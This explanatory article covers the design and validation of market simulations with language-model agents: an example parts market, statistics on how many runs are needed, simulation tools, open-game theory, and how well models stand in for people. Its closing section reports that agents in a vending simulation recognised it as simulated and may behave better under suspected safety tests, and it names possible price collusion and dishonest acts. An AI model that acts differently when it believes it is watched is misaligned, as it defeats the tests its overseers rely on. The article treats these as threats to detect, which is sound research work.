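
A supplier's agent sees its own costs, capacity and past sales, along with all four suppliers' past prices. A factory's agent sees this week's prices, its own stock and its past deliveries. It does not see the other factories' orders or how much the suppliers can make, so it has to infer the shortage from its own deliveries and from prices.

These choices can determine the result, as the pricing experiments with hidden rival prices showed, so a researcher may want to test them separately. For example, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* compares two versions of a 48-week Beer Game that differ only in what agents can see, with 11 groups of agents in each version. In one version, agents know only their own history, and in the other they also see every team member's inventory position.

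Each supplier's agent may name one price a week, and each factory's agent may name an order for each supplier. One week then runs as follows:

```
if the week is 21, 22, 23 or 24: capacity = 200
otherwise: capacity = 400

for each factory:
    add last week's shipments to its stock
    use up to 100 parts from stock
    missing = 100 - parts used

for each supplier:
    price = decide_price(own costs, capacity and sales;
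                         everyone's past prices)

for each factory:
    orders = decide_orders(this week's prices;
                           own stock and past deliveries)

for each supplier:
    total = all the orders it received
    if total <= capacity: ship every order in full
    otherwise: ship each factory
               its order × capacity / total

charge factories for the parts shipped and stored
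save prices, orders, shipments, stock and missing parts
```

The software keeps each price secret until all four suppliers have decided, and does the same with the factories' orders. It also needs a way to handle replies that it cannot read or that break the rules, such as a negative order. It could ask the agent once more and, if that fails, reuse the agent's last valid decision and record the failure. Without that record, the correction would hide a serious weakness, such as some models' rule-breaking in the Beer Game.

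The agents cannot message one another. A researcher could add messages as a separate test, as Wu and colleagues did when they let two competing firms each speak up to three times before setting their prices.

### Rules, learning programs or language models

In the pseudocode, `decide_price` and `decide_orders` can call any decision method, provided that it takes the same information and returns the same kind of answer. A researcher can therefore replace a language model with a simple rule and leave the rest of the market alone. (Open games, which are pieces of a game with inputs and outputs, give this idea a mathematical form.)

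Q-learning would suit this market poorly. Each program would need a table with an entry for every price it could choose after every combination of last week's prices. Four suppliers with 20 possible prices each can produce 160,000 combinations, so the table would have 3.2 million entries, compared with 8,000 for two sellers. A run of 52 weeks is too short to learn so many entries, so the researcher would have to train the programs beforehand. Their behaviour might then depend on which partners they had trained with.

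The example compares three treatments, or versions of the experiment:

- **One model.** All sixteen firms use the same language model, each with its own instructions and history.
- **Mixed models.** Four language models each run one supplier and three factories.
- **Simple rules.** Every supplier charges $11. Every factory orders enough to start the next week with 200 parts, and divides the order equally among the three cheapest suppliers, choosing at random when prices tie.

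For a fair comparison with the mixed market, the researcher should run the one-model market with each of the four models in turn and average the results. If the one-model market used only the worst of the four, almost any mixture would look better, even if variety itself had no effect.

The wording of the instructions can also affect the result. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) recommends sampling from many wordings to check that details which should not matter do not change the result. In the parts market, each run could draw one of ten versions of the same instructions, with the same market rules in all three treatments.

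### What would happen without AI agents?

A researcher can tell little from a price of $14 without knowing what competing suppliers would have charged. The parts market is simple enough that the researcher can calculate that price before any agent makes a decision.

| Comparison case | Price in a normal week | Price during the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | about $10 | about $18 |
| One owner of all four suppliers | about $18 | about $18 |
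| Simple rules | $11 | $11 |

In a normal week, competition pushes the price down to about the cost of making a part. During the shortage, the suppliers can make only 800 of the 1,200 parts needed each week. Each can sell everything it makes for up to $18, the most a part is worth to a factory, and gains nothing by charging less. A price of $18 in those weeks is therefore not evidence of collusion. The researcher can instead look for unusually high prices before week 21 and again from about week 28, when factories following the simple rule would have refilled their stocks.

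Some missing parts are also unavoidable. Over the four weeks of the shortage, the factories need 4,800 parts and the suppliers can make 3,200. If every factory still has its reserve of 100 parts, the reserves cover another 1,200, leaving 400 missing. The simple rules would come close to that minimum, so language models could make deliveries in this market much worse but only slightly better.

The competitive price is based on the assumption that factories look for the cheapest part. If their agents are loyal to one supplier, that supplier can charge more, and the buyers would be partly responsible for the high price. Running AI suppliers with rule-based factories, and then rule-based suppliers with AI factories, would show which side was responsible.

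The shortage also needs a comparison case, because prices might have risen in week 21 without it. *SupplyNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching simulator in which students can cause a disruption, or return to an earlier point and continue differently from there. A researcher could likewise save the parts market at the end of week 20, then continue it many times with the shortage and many times without. The repeated runs are necessary because language models may choose differently even from the same starting point.

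### Five measures of harm

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value if all is well |
|---|---|---|
| Price over the competitive level | (average price − $10) / $10, in weeks 28 to 52 | 0% |
| Unserved demand | Missing parts over the year, minus the unavoidable 400 | 0 |
| Concentration | Share of all parts ordered that the most popular supplier was asked for | 25% |
| Correlation between firms' choices | Correlation between factories' orders, after subtracting what the simple rule would have ordered | 0 |
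| Worst-case cost | Factories' average total cost in the most expensive 5% of runs | Close to the overall average |

The simulation has to measure concentration from orders, because deliveries would hide the problem. If all twelve factories order only from supplier 1, it receives orders for 1,200 parts and ships 400. Orders for the remaining 800 go unfilled while the other three suppliers stand idle, but the delivery records show only that supplier 1 is working at full capacity.

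Factories' orders can be correlated for good reasons. When deliveries fall, all factories should order more to rebuild their stocks, whatever software they use. Subtracting the simple rule's order for the same stock and prices from each agent's order removes this shared response. If the remaining differences are still correlated, the agents may be making the same mistake.

The total cost in the last measure includes what factories pay for parts and storage, plus $18 for each missing part. The single worst run would be a poor measure, because it tends to get worse as the researcher adds runs. If one run in a hundred ends in disaster, 30 runs have a 26% chance of including at least one disaster, and 320 runs have a 96% chance.

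Other questions need other measures. *AIM-Bench*, for example, also scores inventory agents on how quickly they turn over their stock.

### Why one run can mislead

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) calls the reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier simulations with language models, and repeats its own simulation of an online forum 30 times. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), the source of the Beer Game comparison with students, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that the standard deviation of GPT-5 mini's costs was 45% of the average.

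Suppose costs in the parts market vary just as much, and one treatment is 10% cheaper than another on average. If the researcher runs each treatment once, the cheaper one will look more expensive about 44% of the time, assuming costs follow a bell curve.

Averaging over more runs reduces the error, but slowly. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With 30 runs it is 45% / √30, or about 8%, so a difference of 10% between two such averages could easily be chance.

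Researchers plan for this by choosing the power they want, which is the probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For a power of 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of runs per treatment is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a standard deviation of 45% and a difference of 10%, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 20.25, or about 318 runs of each treatment. Detecting a 5% difference would take four times as many.

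| Runs of each treatment | Chance of detecting a 10% difference |
|---|---|
| 30 | 14% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 320 | 80% |

With 30 runs per treatment, only differences of about 33% or more would be reliably detectable. Agents whose behavior varies less need fewer runs. For Qwen-3 4B, with 26% variation, about 106 runs per treatment would be enough to detect a 10% difference.

Many researchers choose a round number of runs instead of calculating how many they need. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) compares a fixed 100 runs with a number chosen to suit the test, and finds that the second approach misses far fewer real differences. Researchers can also do too many runs when each one takes little computing. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) points out that even a slight difference becomes statistically significant with enough runs. With 100,000 runs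 of each treatment, a researcher could reliably detect a cost difference of 0.6%, which might not matter to any factory. Researchers should therefore decide the smallest difference worth finding before they choose the number of runs.

The runs must also be independent. A simulation draws its random numbers from a long sequence that starts from a number called the seed. *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015) recommends a separate sequence for each run and advises against using the run's number as its seed, to avoid overlapping or related sequences.

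In many simulations, giving two treatments the same random events reduces the number of runs needed, because luck affects both equally. But the method would not reduce GPT-5 mini's 45%, because customer demand was already the same in every run.

### What can existing tools test?

The parts market's rules fit on a page, so a researcher can code it from scratch. The researcher can also adapt an existing tool, such as ABIDES, Concordia or Smart Agent-Based Modeling (SABM), depending on the question.

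| Tool | What it tests well | What the parts market would still need |
|---|---|---|
| ABIDES | Speed, message delays and the effect of changing one trader | Suppliers, factories and deliveries |
| Concordia | Negotiation and actions the researcher did not list in advance | Exact rules for prices, stock and money |
| SABM | The effect of instructions, planning and conversation on language-model agents | More firms, an allocation rule and a shock |

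*ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) can simulate a stock exchange with tens of thousands of trading programs. Every message between them goes into a queue and arrives after a delay that depends partly on how long the sender took to decide. In a simulated parts shortage, the same design would show whether a fast rule-based program could buy up the parts while a language model was still working out its order.

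ABIDES also gives each trader its own sequence of random numbers. If all traders shared one sequence, a trader with a new strategy might draw an extra number and change the numbers every later trader received. With separate sequences, the other traders behave differently only if the market has changed. Byrd and colleagues can therefore run the same trading day with and without one large order, which nobody can do on a real exchange.

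The software comes with simple trading programs and sudden "megashock" events, according to *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019). Its basic agent contains nothing specific to finance, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020). A researcher could therefore adapt it to represent a kettle factory, but would need to write new code for the factory's decisions and the physical delivery of parts.

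In Google DeepMind's Concordia, an agent writes in ordinary language what it will try to do, and a program called the Game Master decides what happens, like the referee in a tabletop role-playing game. A factory's agent could offer to lend parts to a competitor, even if the researcher never listed lending as an option. The Game Master also tracks quantities such as money and can block a payment that an agent cannot afford.

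This freedom is a problem for market experiments because the Game Master is usually a language model too, and if it miscounted a delivery, the error could look like a real shortage. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that lets researchers combine ordinary code with language-model judgement. All agents can submit market orders at the same time, and one agent can represent a whole company with its own accounts. In the parts market, code should handle stock, prices and payments, and the Game Master should interpret only unusual proposals. Magentic Marketplace is a closer starting point if the buyers and sellers only need to search, exchange messages and pay.

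SABM, a method with published example code, includes a pricing example in which two GPT-4 agents sell competing products that cost $2 to make. The competitive price is $6 and the monopoly price is $8. Each agent sees the last 20 rounds and reviews its strategy every 20 rounds. In the run that Wu and colleagues show, prices settled at around $7. Prices settled at around $6.30 without the strategy reviews, and telling the agents to adjust prices aggressively led to repeated price wars.

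These results show what the method can test, but they are weak evidence about pricing. Wu and colleagues ran each version five times and reported one run of each, after checking that all five met the same stopping condition. One such condition was that prices stayed within a $2 range for 800 rounds. The competitive and monopoly prices are $2 apart, so two runs could meet this condition with very different prices.

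Others have since used the method to study competition policy. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* describes a study by Neves and Bussmann, who ran a two-seller market in English and Portuguese and found that the language affected the outcome.

Small markets like these leave out much of what happens when many agents interact. Lee, Bu and colleagues criticise economic simulations in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) for often using only two agents and fixed ways of interacting. They want researchers to be able to adjust the number of agents, their goals, their freedom to act and the rules they follow, but warn that too much complexity makes causes hard to identify. The parts market has sixteen firms as a compromise, which is enough for a crowd to form at one supplier but few enough for a researcher to read every decision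 in a run that goes badly.

### The price of using language models

One run of the parts market requires 16 decisions a week for 52 weeks, or 832 in all. Suppose each decision uses 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output (a token is a word or part of a word), and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Real prices vary widely between models.

| | Language models | Simple rules |
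|---|---|---|
| One run | $4.58 | Almost nothing |
| 320 runs | About $1,460 | Almost nothing |
| Same seed, same result? | Not guaranteed | Yes, if the code is unchanged |

The one-model and mixed treatments would together cost about $2,900, or about $15,000 with a reasoning model that wrote ten times as much before each decision. Wu and colleagues warn that simulations slow down considerably as the number of agents grows.

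Such costs rule out some standard checks. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) explains how to find the necessary number of runs by comparing groups of different sizes until their results agree. Its worked example, a simulation of DNA damage in cells, used 9,120 runs to establish that 100 were enough. At $4.58 per run, the same check would cost about $42,000. A cheaper approach is to find mistakes in the simulated market using agents that follow simple rules, run a few dozen trials with language models to estimate the variation, and then calculate how many more are needed.

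Experiments that use language models are hard to repeat exactly. ABIDES guarantees an identical run when the seed and settings are the same, but a language model's replies vary and its provider may update it. Wu and colleagues, who used gpt-4-0314, therefore advise researchers to keep track of the exact version. If a provider withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can run the experiment again. A model with published weights avoids this because other researchers can keep their own copy. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), for instance, ran its Concordia simulations on Google's open model Gemma 2. But a firm may want to test the commercial model it plans to use.

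The logs should include the model version and settings, the full text each agent received, its complete reply, and the decision that the software extracted from it. Other researchers can then recalculate every measure and look for errors. But they cannot use the saved replies to find out what would have happened if the shortage had lasted a week longer, because the agents would have received different information and might have ordered differently.

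## What does compositional game theory add to such simulations?

A researcher who simulates a market like the one in the parts example usually writes its rules twice, once in mathematics and once as a program. According to the CyberCat Institute, this translation is slow and tends to introduce errors that are hard to detect. For example, if a programmer charges factories for the parts they ordered instead of the parts they received, the simulation still runs and may produce believable prices. The institute proposed writing the model directly in a programming language so close to the mathematics that nobody has to translate.

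The mathematics behind that language is compositional game theory, which builds large games out of small ones. Game theorists normally describe a market as a whole, with every player, choice and payoff, so adding a third wholesaler means writing a new game. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) introduces open games, which are pieces that a modeller can reuse. A choice that is best for one piece on its own may be a bad one once the piece is joined to others, so an open game's surroundings are left unspecified until the modeller connects it to something.

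### The parts of an open game

Take the pottery that makes mugs for $2 each and the shop that sells them. In an open game for the shop, four kinds of information pass between the shop and the rest of the market.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the shop |
|---|---|---|
| X | What the player observes before choosing | Wholesale price |
| Y | What the player can choose | Number of mugs to sell per hour |
| R | What comes back as a result | Retail price that customers pay |
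| S | What the piece passes back to the one before it | The pottery's profit |

X and Y run forwards in time. R and S run backwards, because a player has to think now about a payment that will arrive later. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes this as counterfactual reasoning that flows from the future to the present. The whole piece is written (X, S) → (Y, R).

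An open game also has four internal components:

- Σ is the set of possible strategies. A strategy for the shop, written τ, is a rule that gives a number of mugs for every wholesale price.
- P, the play function, applies a strategy to an observation. At a wholesale price of w, the shop sells P(τ, w) = τ(w) mugs.
- C, the coplay function, works out what to pass back. Here that is the pottery's profit, (w − 2) × τ(w).
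- B, the best-response function, tests strategies in a given context.

A context consists of x, what has already happened, and k, a function that gives the result of every choice the player could make. For the shop, x is the wholesale price, w. Customers pay 10 − q dollars per mug when the shop sells q mugs an hour, so k(q) = 10 − q. A strategy passes the test if it picks the number of mugs that maximizes the shop's profit, (k(q) − w) × q. At a wholesale price of $6, selling two mugs earns $4 and selling three earns $3, so a strategy of always selling three fails.

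When a piece contains several players, B tests whether each player's strategy is best if all the others keep theirs. If every player's strategy passes, the combination is a Nash equilibrium. The modeller can also give players goals other than profit by replacing "as large as possible" with another rule for which choices are acceptable. Ghani and colleagues give the example of a player who only wants to match someone else's choice.

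### Joining pieces in sequence and side by side

The pottery's piece is simpler. It observes nothing, chooses a wholesale price, gets its profit back and passes nothing further back. Using 1 to mean "nothing", the two pieces are:

- Pottery: (1, 1) → (wholesale price, pottery's profit)
- Shop: (wholesale price, pottery's profit) → (mugs, retail price)

They fit together because the right-hand side of the pottery's piece matches the left-hand side of the shop's. Joining them also creates the pottery's context, which I'll write as k′ to distinguish it from the shop's:

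k′(w) = C(τ, w, k(P(τ, w))) = (w − 2) × τ(w)

Read from the inside out, the formula takes a wholesale price, finds how many mugs the shop would sell and then what customers would pay, and passes the pottery's profit back. If the shop sells (10 − w)/2 mugs, this gives the profit formula that led to the $6 wholesale price earlier. The modeller doesn't have to write the profit formula, because it follows from the connection.

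Strategies that rely on empty threats can also pass the joined test, because it checks the shop's choice only at the wholesale price the pottery actually charges. Suppose the shop's rule is to sell (10 − w)/2 mugs at any wholesale price w up to $3 and none above it. The pottery then does best by charging $3, and the shop's choice at $3 is also its best, so both strategies pass. But the shop's threat to sell nothing above $3 is empty, since refusing to sell mugs at a wholesale price of $6, for example, would mean giving up $4 an hour in profit. Game theorists rule out empty threats with a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, which Ghani and colleagues left for later work.

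Pieces joined side by side choose at the same time, and the test for each holds the other's choice fixed. If two kettle wholesalers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one's context is

k₁(p₁) = (p₁ − 10) × (22,000 − 2,000p₁ + 1,000p₂).

Both pass at $14 and fail at $16, where either would gain by dropping to $14.50. Modellers can use both kinds of joining in one model. In an example from Ghani and colleagues, a monopoly tyre maker sets its price, then two rival car makers see it and simultaneously decide how much to produce.

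Ghani and colleagues show that open games have the same Nash equilibria as the standard versions, so modelling a market as an open game gives no new predictions about it. Any advantage would come from the model being easier to build and change.

Their paper also leaves out repeated games, which matter most for pricing. A one-week test would reject $16 even if a credible threat held the price there. Researchers have since developed ways to repeat open games.

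### Changing what makes the decision

The CyberCat Institute's open game engine is free software for building and analysing these games, written as an extension of the programming language Haskell. In the mathematical theory, the best-response test only gives true or false. The institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025) explains that the software returns a fuller record, including the player's move and payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and the information the player had. For the wholesalers at $16, it would list $14.50 as the better price.

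To make a player learn, the programmers replace this record with the payoff alone and send the payoff to a separate program that adjusts the player's strategy. The table shows how the shop's piece would change with different decision methods. The pottery's piece and the connection between the two stay the same.

| | Best response | Q-learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A rule for every wholesale price | A table of estimated profits | The model's weights, settings and instructions |
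| Choosing | Apply the rule | Usually pick the highest entry | Send the price as text and extract a number from the reply |
| Use of the payoff | Test whether another choice pays better | Update the table | Add it to the history in the next request |

The 2016 theory of open games covers only strategies without randomness, so it is not enough for the language-model column. Later versions allow for chance and private information.

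In *Reinforcement Learning for Open Games*, Karachalias and van der Silk (2022) showed the swap working with simpler players. They wrote the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray, as an open game in Haskell. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got 5 and the other got 0. The players ran in Python, using the machine-learning library RLlib, and exchanged moves and payoffs with the game over a network connection. Each player could follow a fixed rule, move at random or learn.

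Against an opponent that always betrayed, the learning program learned to betray. Two learning programs betrayed each other when the game restarted after a few rounds, but learned to cooperate when it lasted 100 rounds. Only mutual betrayal would pass a test of a single round, so such a test would not have predicted this cooperation. Karachalias and van der Silk did not test their trained programs against unfamiliar opponents. Eschenbaum and colleagues' pricing programs failed to sustain high prices against such opponents.

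### When both boxes call the same model

In an ordinary open game, the equilibrium test changes one player's strategy at a time. That suits firms that decide separately, but if two wholesalers use the same language model, an update to the model can change both their prices at once.

*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) provides a way to represent this by giving each box an extra input for whatever controls it and an extra output for its objective. It also fixes a technical problem with open games in which one agent makes several decisions. A modeller could therefore draw one control wire for the language model's weights, split it, and connect it to both wholesalers. Each wholesaler would also have its own wire for its instructions and sales history.

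The answer can depend on what the shared wire carries. If it forced both wholesalers to charge the same price p, each would earn (p − 10) × (22,000 − 1,000p), which is highest at $16. With separate controls, only $14 passes the test. Real copies of a model fall somewhere between these two cases, since copies of GPT-5 mini charged very different prices when their instructions differed. To draw the diagram, the modeller has to state how the firms are connected, but only experiments can show how strong the connection is. Representing Cao and Hu's theory of retraining would require adding a program that adjusts the shared model using both firms' profits.

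Categorical cybernetics is the study of controlled, two-way processes like these, using category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how things combine. In a game, moves go forwards and payoffs come back, and several machine learning methods have the same structure. When developers train a neural network, data pass forwards through its layers and corrections pass backwards. Q-learning passes an estimate of future profit back from next week to this one. The Bayes Centre's *Introduction to categorical cybernetics* (2023), an announcement of a talk by the mathematician Jules Hedges, lists derivatives, payoffs and values in reinforcement learning among the things that combine in this way. Because of this shared structure, the engine's programmers could adapt an equilibrium checker for learning without redesigning how its pieces connect.

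### Are the models faster to build, and do they tell us more?

The institute claims in its proposal that its models are "2 orders of magnitude faster and cheaper to build", though not inherently more accurate. It gives no measurements and does not name the projects it compared. In a later essay, the CyberCat Institute (2024) describes faster modelling as an aim of its software.

There is better evidence that the engine is usable. Eschenbaum and colleagues ran their pricing experiments on it together with RLlib, and the institute has used it to analyse a simplified version of the rules for rewarding people who help run the Ethereum blockchain. *Composing games into complex institutions*, by Frey, Hedges and colleagues, applies the approach to social institutions. None of this shows how long the same models would have taken in ordinary Python. Karachalias and van der Silk also had to define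 each game's learning set-up and split their multi-step games into pieces by hand, although they expected that software could automate the splitting for many games. A fair test would give several teams the same written description of a market, have half of them use the engine, and compare their hours and errors.

The proposal's more ambitious aim is "qualitative" knowledge about AI agents, meaning conclusions that can be held with more confidence than simulation results allow. Mathematics can provide this for some pricing programs. In the institute's 2025 work on airline pricing, if a competitor's pricing policy is fixed and a program learns the best response to it, there are strong guarantees that learning will settle. If both airlines' programs learn at once, there are few guarantees, although the institute says the method usually works well in practice. The guarantees also depend on knowing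 the learning rule. A language model that sets prices from written instructions has no such rule to analyse, and the institute has not published a theorem about how one would behave in a market.

### What became of the proposal?

The CyberCat Institute does not appear to have published the simulations with language models that it proposed in 2023. Its engine could already call a Q-learning program at that time, and the institute said that switching to a language model would be easy. Its *Categories* page lists three posts on AI safety: the proposal itself, one on keeping a system within safe limits, and one on neural networks whose preferences stay fixed as they learn. The projects on its *Open Game Engine* page cover blockchain contracts, pricing algorithms and mathematical foundations. Neither page lists a language-model simulation, though members may have published one elsewhere.

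The commercial side has developed further. The CyberCat Institute (2025) says it began as a network of researchers in 2022 and became a non-profit in 2024. In 2023 the engine became the basis of 20squares, a company that does economic modelling for blockchains and that the institute describes as profitable. An international airline became a client for a separate pricing engine. By June 2025, the institute had spent six months on a pilot with a major airline, developing prices that take competitors' behaviour into account. It expected the method to do especially well with connecting flights, which link many small markets, but reported no results. The institute is therefore helping to build a kind of software whose risks it had proposed to study, though a pilot with one airline does not create the shared supplier it had warned about.

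### Why language models are hard to check

A best-response test needs a list of possible strategies. No such list exists for a language model, because its strategy includes a reply to every text it might receive. Even if a strategy only covers prices, the number of possibilities quickly becomes unmanageable. The parts market has 160,000 possible combinations of prices in one week, and 25.6 billion possible sequences of those combinations over two weeks.

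A researcher can still ask a narrower question, such as whether a different price this week would have earned the firm more if its rival's price had stayed the same. A wholesaler charging $16 would have earned more with a lower price. It is harder to find out whether the cut would earn more over several weeks, because the researcher would have to run the simulation many times with the cut and many times without it.

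The test also needs a payoff. The modeller can use the firm's profit, but the agent may not pursue profit as consistently as its instructions require. A failed test would then show that the agent's choice cost the firm money, but not why the agent made it. If the modeller instead counted whatever the language model chose as acceptable, the test would be uninformative because every choice would pass.

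A researcher also doesn't need open games to swap decision methods, because the parts market's code already allows it. In Karachalias and van der Silk's demonstration, RLlib's settings determined which method controlled each player. Other game-theory software can also combine learning with equilibrium analysis. A tutorial for Gambit, a program that computes equilibria, shows how to train agents in another package, OpenSpiel, and compare their strategies with the equilibrium strategies.

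Ordinary code is probably enough for a single simulation of the parts market. Open games could save more work if the researcher later wanted to add a distributor between the suppliers and the factories. The existing pieces could stay largely unchanged. If the researcher had defined prices and quantities as different types, Haskell could also reject a faulty connection, such as one that sends the distributor a price instead of a quantity.

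## How far can the results of such simulations be trusted?

A language model in a simulated market can play two roles. It can stand in for a person, such as a factory's purchasing manager, or it can be tested as itself because a firm is thinking of letting it do the purchasing. In the first role, the model has to order the way people do. In the second, it has to act as it would in a real market, with the instructions, tools and information it would have there, whether or not a person would do the same. Some simulations use models in both roles and need evidence that each is realistic. For example, if AI sellers set prices for language models that stand in for human customers, the sellers may be realistic while the customers are not.

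### Language models as simulated people

The journal *Management Science* organised a project in which several research groups repeated ten well-known experiments on business decisions with new human participants. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* then gave nine of these experiments to 11 language models, leaving out one that tested how fast people could move sliders on a screen. Each model received nearly the same instructions as the human participants and was told to maximise profit, with no hint of how people tend to behave. A model counted as matching an experiment only if its answers showed the same effect as people's, in the same direction, and the effect was statistically significant at the 1% level.

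| What people did | Models that matched, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Overreacted to forecasting errors when demand was stable and underreacted when it was not | 11 |
| Shared useful forecasts with suppliers, who partly trusted them | 10 |
| Ordered too few high-profit products and too many low-profit ones | 9 |
| Ordered more when they financed the stock themselves than when customers did | 7 |
| Set higher minimum prices in auctions with more bidders | 5 |
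| Bid less if they also learned how far they had outbid the runner-up | 5 |
| Traded more efficiently when a fixed fee was presented as a quantity discount | 5 |
| Ordered more steadily in the Beer Game when they could see one another's stock | 2 |
| Read a long queue as a sign of quality and no queue as a warning | 0 |

The researchers conclude that the models largely reproduce the human effects, but their table shows 54 matches out of a possible 99. Small models lower the total, and the two best models, both versions of Qwen2.5, matched seven experiments each. An effect in the right direction can also count as a miss if it was too weak.

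The models matched human results less often when participants had to respond to one another, as they do in markets and supply chains. They matched 67% of the time in the five experiments with a single decision-maker and 39% in the four with several. More capable models were not always closer to people. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini matched the Beer Game result.

In the queue experiment, four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait for the next customer. If some customers know whether the product is good, a long wait suggests that they bought it. When informed customers might be present, DeepSeek-V3's purchase rate at a three-week wait rose from 0.7% to 89.1%, but it also kept buying when there was no queue. GPT-4 correctly became wary when there was no queue, but did not treat a long queue as a sign of quality. The smallest Llama model failed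 at an easier task, making the best choice only 39% of the time even when told the product's true value, so later customers could learn very little from its purchases. The researchers therefore recommend checking each role separately as well as the overall result.

### The right direction but the wrong amount

A model can match the direction of an effect and still get its size badly wrong. In the forecasting experiment, where all 11 models matched the direction, the researchers estimated how much of the latest error each forecaster corrected in the next forecast.

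| | Stable demand | Unstable demand |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0% | 94% |
| People | 59% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 71% |

GPT-4 was closer than people to the best answer when demand was stable, but much further from it when demand was unstable. Suppose a shop aims to hold two weeks of forecast sales, and customer demand varies at random around a constant average. If the shop adjusts its forecast by 59% of each error, its orders have about 5.3 times the variance of demand. If it adjusts by 16%, the ratio is only about 1.8. A simulation that used GPT-4 in place of human managers could therefore greatly understate the bullwhip effect in a human supply chain.

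The models' answers also had the wrong spread. The researchers measured how far the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of people's answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, differences in spread made up more than 70% of this distance in at least some conditions of four experiments. When people ordered a high-profit product, their orders varied widely, while those of four strong models clustered around a few values. If a shop's human managers order 100 kettles on average, with a standard deviation of 20, they will order more than 120 about 16% of the time. Simulated managers with the same average but a standard deviation of 5 would almost never order that many, and a wholesaler who relied on the simulation would hold too little stock.

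Asking Llama to explain its reasoning first brought its answers closer to people's in some experiments and moved them further away in others. Doing so changed the average answer more than the spread of answers. In several experiments, the model chose a quantity and repeated it round after round, while people kept reacting to recent results. Adjusting the settings that control the randomness of a model's replies helped more consistently. But the researchers could tell which settings worked because they had human data to compare with, and a researcher simulating a new market may have none.

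None of the 11 models was a reasoning model, so these results are weak evidence about the newest models. Better reasoning might even make a model a worse substitute for people, since earlier research found that larger models sometimes give unnaturally accurate answers.

### Wording and memorised games

When a simulation tests how a model itself behaves, a result that depends on incidental wording is of little use. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents, for example, charged noticeably different prices under two prompts with the same goal. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) cites supply-chain experiments in which the prompt's settings and the choice of model provider could largely determine how firms split the gains from trade.

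A researcher with ten versions of the instructions, as in the parts market, can check for this by comparing the treatments separately under each version. If two treatments did not really differ, the same one would come out ahead in all ten comparisons only about once in 500 attempts. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such checks in its title.

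Wording can also change during a run if agents exchange messages. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that a small change in one message becomes part of what the next agent reads and can push the simulation towards a different outcome. A researcher can test this by returning to a saved week, rephrasing one message without changing its meaning, and continuing the simulation many times from each version.

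Another danger is that the experiment is already in a model's training data. Descriptions of the Beer Game are easy to find, and many include the jump in demand from four cases to eight. An agent that recalls this could prepare for the jump without being good at managing stock. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar objection, that results from the best-known simulations of social behaviour look the same whether agents respond to one another or repeat experiments they were trained on.

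That study's main check is to send every model the same fixed series of offers and record which ones it accepts. This matters because a model that is always offered half the money in ordinary play has no chance to refuse a tenth. To test whether agents have memorised a well-known game, a researcher could change its details. In the Beer Game, kettles could replace beer, and demand could rise from seven to 11 in week nine. In the standard pricing market, multiplying every amount of money by 3.7 would raise the competitive price from 1.47 to about 5.44 and the monopoly price from 1.92 to about 7.10. Agents that had memorised the usual prices would then do much worse, while agents that had learned from the market should end up about as far above the competitive price as before, in percentage terms.

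Memorised knowledge is a more serious problem when the model simulates a person than when the simulation tests the AI agent itself. A pricing agent used in a real market will also have been trained on text about price wars, so a test of the agent should include that knowledge. The knowledge distorts the test only if the agent recognises the textbook example but would not recognise the same situation in a real market.

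### Agents that recognise a test

The models in Andon Labs' vending simulation realised the business was simulated. An agent that suspects a safety test might behave better than it would in a real business, while one that thinks it is playing a game might behave worse. Researchers therefore can't correct for this by assuming that real results would always be worse.

One precaution is to keep the experiment's purpose out of the agents' instructions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates AI providers and their regulators, never uses words such as "gaming" or "exploitability" in an agent's prompt. Its providers also find out about a regulator's intervention only by seeing the effects. These choices follow a checklist by Zhou and colleagues, who list agents' awareness of the hypothesis as one of six common threats to such simulations.

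An agent may guess that the market is simulated, however carefully its instructions are worded. Researchers can search the agents' notes for words such as "test" and "simulation", and compare the runs with and without them. But an agent may suspect a test without writing it down, and strange events in a run may be what made the agent suspicious. A better check is to tell half the agents, chosen at random, that the market is simulated. If they charge the same prices as the others, suspicion probably has little effect, unless all the agents had already guessed.

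The most convincing check is to compare the simulation with the agent's records from a real business. Andon Labs could make this comparison because it runs both simulated and real shops, though dishonest acts that are rare in real shops might take a long time to appear.

### New models and simplified markets

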